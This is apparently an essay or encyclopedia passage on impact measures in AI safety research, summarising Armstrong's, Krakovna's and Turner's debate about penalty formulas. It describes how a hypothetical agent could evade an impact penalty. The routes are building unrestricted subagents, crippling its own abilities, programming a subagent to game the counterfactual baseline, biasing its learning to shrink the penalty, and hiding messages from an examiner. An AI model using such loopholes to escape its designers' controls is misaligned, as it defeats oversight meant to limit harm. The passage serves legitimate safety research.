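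If a guard blocks a robot's way, it is harder to tell from the result how much the robot had to think. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a cannon has to see where the guard is. An unarmed robot has to bargain with, charm or trick the guard. All three may get past, though the unarmed robot has to think much harder. Armstrong hoped to use many such obstacles to build a scale of information processing, but expected the attempt to fail "without something more".

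An AI may not have to build its helper. A commenter on the November 2013 post suggested that the AI could leave a message for a much later AI, too faint for the imaginary examiner P to detect. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem, but pointed out that it required the later AI to be dangerous, which would be very bad in any case.

### A robot that builds another robot

In 2020 Armstrong argued that a subagent could defeat attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The first example in his series, in a post called *Appendix*, places a robot at one end of a very long corridor. The robot earns its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along one side contain glowing squares, and any robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

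The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which is for the robot to stand on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting from a glowing square. If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, the robot can attain a value of γᵏ⁺¹ for this goal, where γ is the discount for each turn of delay. The robot starts two moves away, so if γ is 0.9 (an invented figure), the attainable value is 0.729. Moving one square closer would raise it to 0.81. If μ is large, the robot will therefore zigzag down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest glowing square. The penalty works as intended until the robot finds materials to build a second robot.

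1. The robot builds the second one without moving closer to an alcove. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the glowing square itself, so the attainable value stays at 0.729 and there is no penalty.
2. The second robot walks into the alcove, gains the power to teleport, and uses it to press the blue button.
3. The first robot does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares each of its actions with doing nothing, and since doing nothing is now its action, the two sides are equal. The penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

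The plan is worthwhile if it takes fewer turns than walking, since a later reward is worth less. A reader asked whether the first robot would get any reward if the second pressed the button. Armstrong answered that it would, and that if the rules required the first robot to be at the button, the second could cripple it and carry it there.

Armstrong examined the building stage more closely in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, a robot builds a subagent without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. The subagent cannot interfere with the robot's route to the red button during those two turns, so switching the subagent on does not incur a penalty either.

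Krakovna's and Turner's groups had their agents compare an action's consequences over a longer period, which makes a delay of two turns too short. Armstrong replied with a different program for the subagent. If the comparison assumes that the robot will follow some policy π₀ for the next few turns, the subagent preserves the robot's abilities while the robot follows π₀ and is free to do anything once it deviates. The robot actually does nothing, so the subagent is free as soon as π₀ requires an action.

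This fails if π₀ is a policy of doing nothing, because the subagent then cannot tell the simulated future from the real one. Both groups used that policy in their simulations. Armstrong's argument therefore leaves some restrictions in place in the version they recommended. Once the subagent exists, the stepwise baseline with simulated inaction behaves like an ordinary inaction baseline that starts when the robot finishes building. Armstrong then asked how much protection an inaction baseline gives.

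### Gaining power and losing it

In Armstrong's second grid, a winding corridor and a short one both lead to the blue button, and the short one passes near the red button. At first, the penalty covers only increases in the robot's ability to reach the red button, compared with a world in which it never moves. The robot has to stay at least eight squares from the red button to avoid a penalty, so it takes the winding corridor.

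If the robot builds a subagent, the subagent can take the short corridor without causing any penalty. The formula measures only how well the robot itself could do if it headed for the red button now, so the robot's measured ability does not change even when the subagent is standing next to the button.

Including the subagent's abilities would mean first identifying the subagent and then deciding what it could have done differently. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by replacing the subagent with a boulder that rolls down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, yet the laws of physics determine its path just as a simple subagent's program determines the subagent's path.

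To escape the penalty, the robot has to give up some control by using a subagent that would not obey it. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the robot could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the robot's measured ability would rise.

The subagent is still somewhat restricted. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor. As the subagent approached it, the robot could obtain the auxiliary reward by waiting, so the penalty would increase. The subagent only has to avoid pressing the button, whereas the robot must avoid becoming able to press it. Armstrong compares the subagent's weaker restriction to his own twenty billion questions, which limit changes to the world but not an agent's ability to make them.

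A subagent did not, however, let the robot get around a penalty for losing power. In this variation, the robot has to give up its own legs to make the subagent mobile, so it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss of ability. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys orders, but then it really has kept its ability to get the button pressed. Armstrong wrote that he was surprised half of the method had held up, since he would not have expected any restriction on losing power to be impossible to get around.

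His results for the different penalties are as follows.

| What the penalty covers | Can a subagent neutralise it under a stepwise baseline? | Can a subagent neutralise it under an inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Decreases in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Increases in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility preservation more than that of relative reachability. Turner wanted attainable utility preservation to stop agents from gaining power, and it fails to do this when an agent can build subagents. Relative reachability restricts losses, and that restriction remains under an inaction baseline.

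A penalty with many auxiliary goals would be harder to keep low than one with a single red button. Armstrong accepted this, but argued that a capable AI would also have far more actions to choose from. It would only need to reduce the penalty below what it would incur by doing the work itself. His examples show that the loophole exists in small worlds where an agent can write any program it likes, but they do not measure how often a trained agent would find it.

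A robot can exploit the loophole without a second robot. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards it. If a measure is based on what an agent could do, the agent can lower its score by restricting its own abilities. A subagent lets the AI choose those restrictions very precisely. In Armstrong's extreme case, the subagent keeps the original AI in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

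### Krakovna's and Turner's replies

Krakovna wanted to separate the effects of the baseline from those of the deviation measure. She suspected that the twenty billion questions would also fail under a stepwise baseline, which matches Armstrong's table. She also expected attainable utility preservation to avoid the problem under an inaction baseline, but this matches only half of the table.

She pointed out that if the agent simulates a period of inaction after building a subagent, the simulation will include whatever the subagent does. Building a subagent therefore does not avoid all penalties, but it does in effect replace a stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline, which can benefit the agent. Her example is a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any bend would lead to a crash, so the stepwise baseline repeatedly penalises the driver for turning the wheel, while an inaction baseline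 does not.

Designers could use a baseline in which the agent never acted at all, but that would again give the agent an incentive to offset its effects. They would have to choose between an agent that takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back, and one that hands the job to a robot with fewer restrictions.

Replying to *Appendix*, Turner wrote that an agent's ability to separate its measured power from its real power was probably the main open problem for impact measures. He then proposed a new penalty that uses no auxiliary goals and instead applies when the agent becomes better able to achieve its own goal, u. This seems to remove the reason for building a subagent. To keep the penalty low, the subagent would have to prevent the agent from becoming better able to achieve u, but the agent would have built it to achieve u.

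Turner's revised penalty is

R(s, a) = max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V(a) is the value of u that the agent could expect to attain after action a, leaving out the immediate reward, and V(∅) is the same after doing nothing. V(s) is the most it could attain from its current state, and Q(s, ∅) is the most it could attain if it first did nothing for one step. The denominator is therefore the value the agent loses by waiting one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from fading when the agent is so powerful that one action changes its prospects very little. Turner tested the formula in the gridworld with an off-switch, where the agent disabled the switch only if μ was 0.125 or less.

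Armstrong found a way around this version too. Suppose a subagent takes N turns to build. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished in N turns, but not if it takes N + 1. The agent then expects the same value of u whether it continues building or pauses, so building never looks better than doing nothing. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty disappears as before. Turner agreed that this was one of the main remaining problems. He doubted that it was fatal, because people had announced fatal problems with his method before and most had turned out to be correctable design faults. But this problem had outlasted all his other corrections, which he acknowledged was evidence of its difficulty.

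The revised penalty also has a drawback, which a critic described in a later discussion. An agent that considers only its ability to pursue u cannot be relied on to avoid side effects, even in principle. Breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task does not change V, so without the random auxiliary goals the agent has no reason to go around it.

A reader of Armstrong's long post doubted that any simple formula would be enough. He imagined that Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. People use a complicated web of rules to decide who is responsible, and the answer depends on many things, including Carl's age. The reader expected that a reliable impact measure would need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a red herring. The SafeLife results support Turner's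 claim about complexity, but they provide little evidence about who is responsible for what a created agent does, because the agents in those experiments were not programming other agents.

### Whether a working measure would help

In the 2019 discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Turner had asked why people doubted that impact measures would be useful. One participant pointed out that researchers often fail to say which of two standards they are aiming for. A method might be safe enough for everyone to use for any purpose, or only safe enough for reducing existential risks, where the benefit could justify some lesser damage. A measure that reliably prevented catastrophes but allowed smaller harms would meet only the lower standard, and somebody would have to restrict what people used it for. Another participant ranked the problem of irrelevant factors first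 in a list of concerns.

*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the penalty is temporary. An AI that is still learning what people want should be cautious, because it may be wrong. It could begin by helping only in low-impact ways, and the penalty could shrink as it gathered evidence about human values. Armstrong had considered a similar combination in the comments on his November 2013 post. He hoped that reduced impact might stop an AI from manipulating people, so that designers could safely use their feedback to teach it.

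A temporary penalty fits the original aim of gaining time, but it gives the AI more reason to tamper with its estimator. If μ falls as the AI becomes more confident about human values, the AI can reduce its penalty by becoming overconfident. For example, it might ask only questions whose answers it expected to confirm its current view. People outside the AI would therefore have to judge when it had learned enough.

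Researchers also disagreed about whether an impact measure can do without human values. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Krakovna said a measure probably cannot be both independent of values and useful in the way people want. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which an agent must know something about people's preferences to judge its own impact. Turner, by contrast, had been excited about attainable utility partly because it needed no information about human values. One of his examples used a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which almost any attempt to seize power would make easier.

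Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A measure can detect that an AI is becoming much harder to switch off without any information about what people care about, but an AI deciding whether spilling a bucket of water matters needs to know whether anyone wanted the water. Naiff and Goel accept this when they suggest that an AI learn from people which changes count as large, and so give up on finding a formula that works without such knowledge.

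Turner later became less optimistic about low-impact objectives. He still thought they could work in small deployments, where a robot with the wrong goal might move to a distant part of a warehouse instead of smashing the furniture, but he was not optimistic about using them to control an AI powerful enough to transform society. He also came to think that treating a reward function as the agent's goal was a mistake, because reward mainly adjusts the system's internal workings during training and does not specify its goal.

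If that is right, it weakens both Armstrong's counterexample and the hope behind the penalty. The robots in his grids look for loopholes in R because the formula is their goal. A system trained with the same penalty might never aim to keep R low, so it would have no reason to build a subagent to get around the penalty. For the same reason, it might have no aversion to large impacts in situations its training did not cover.
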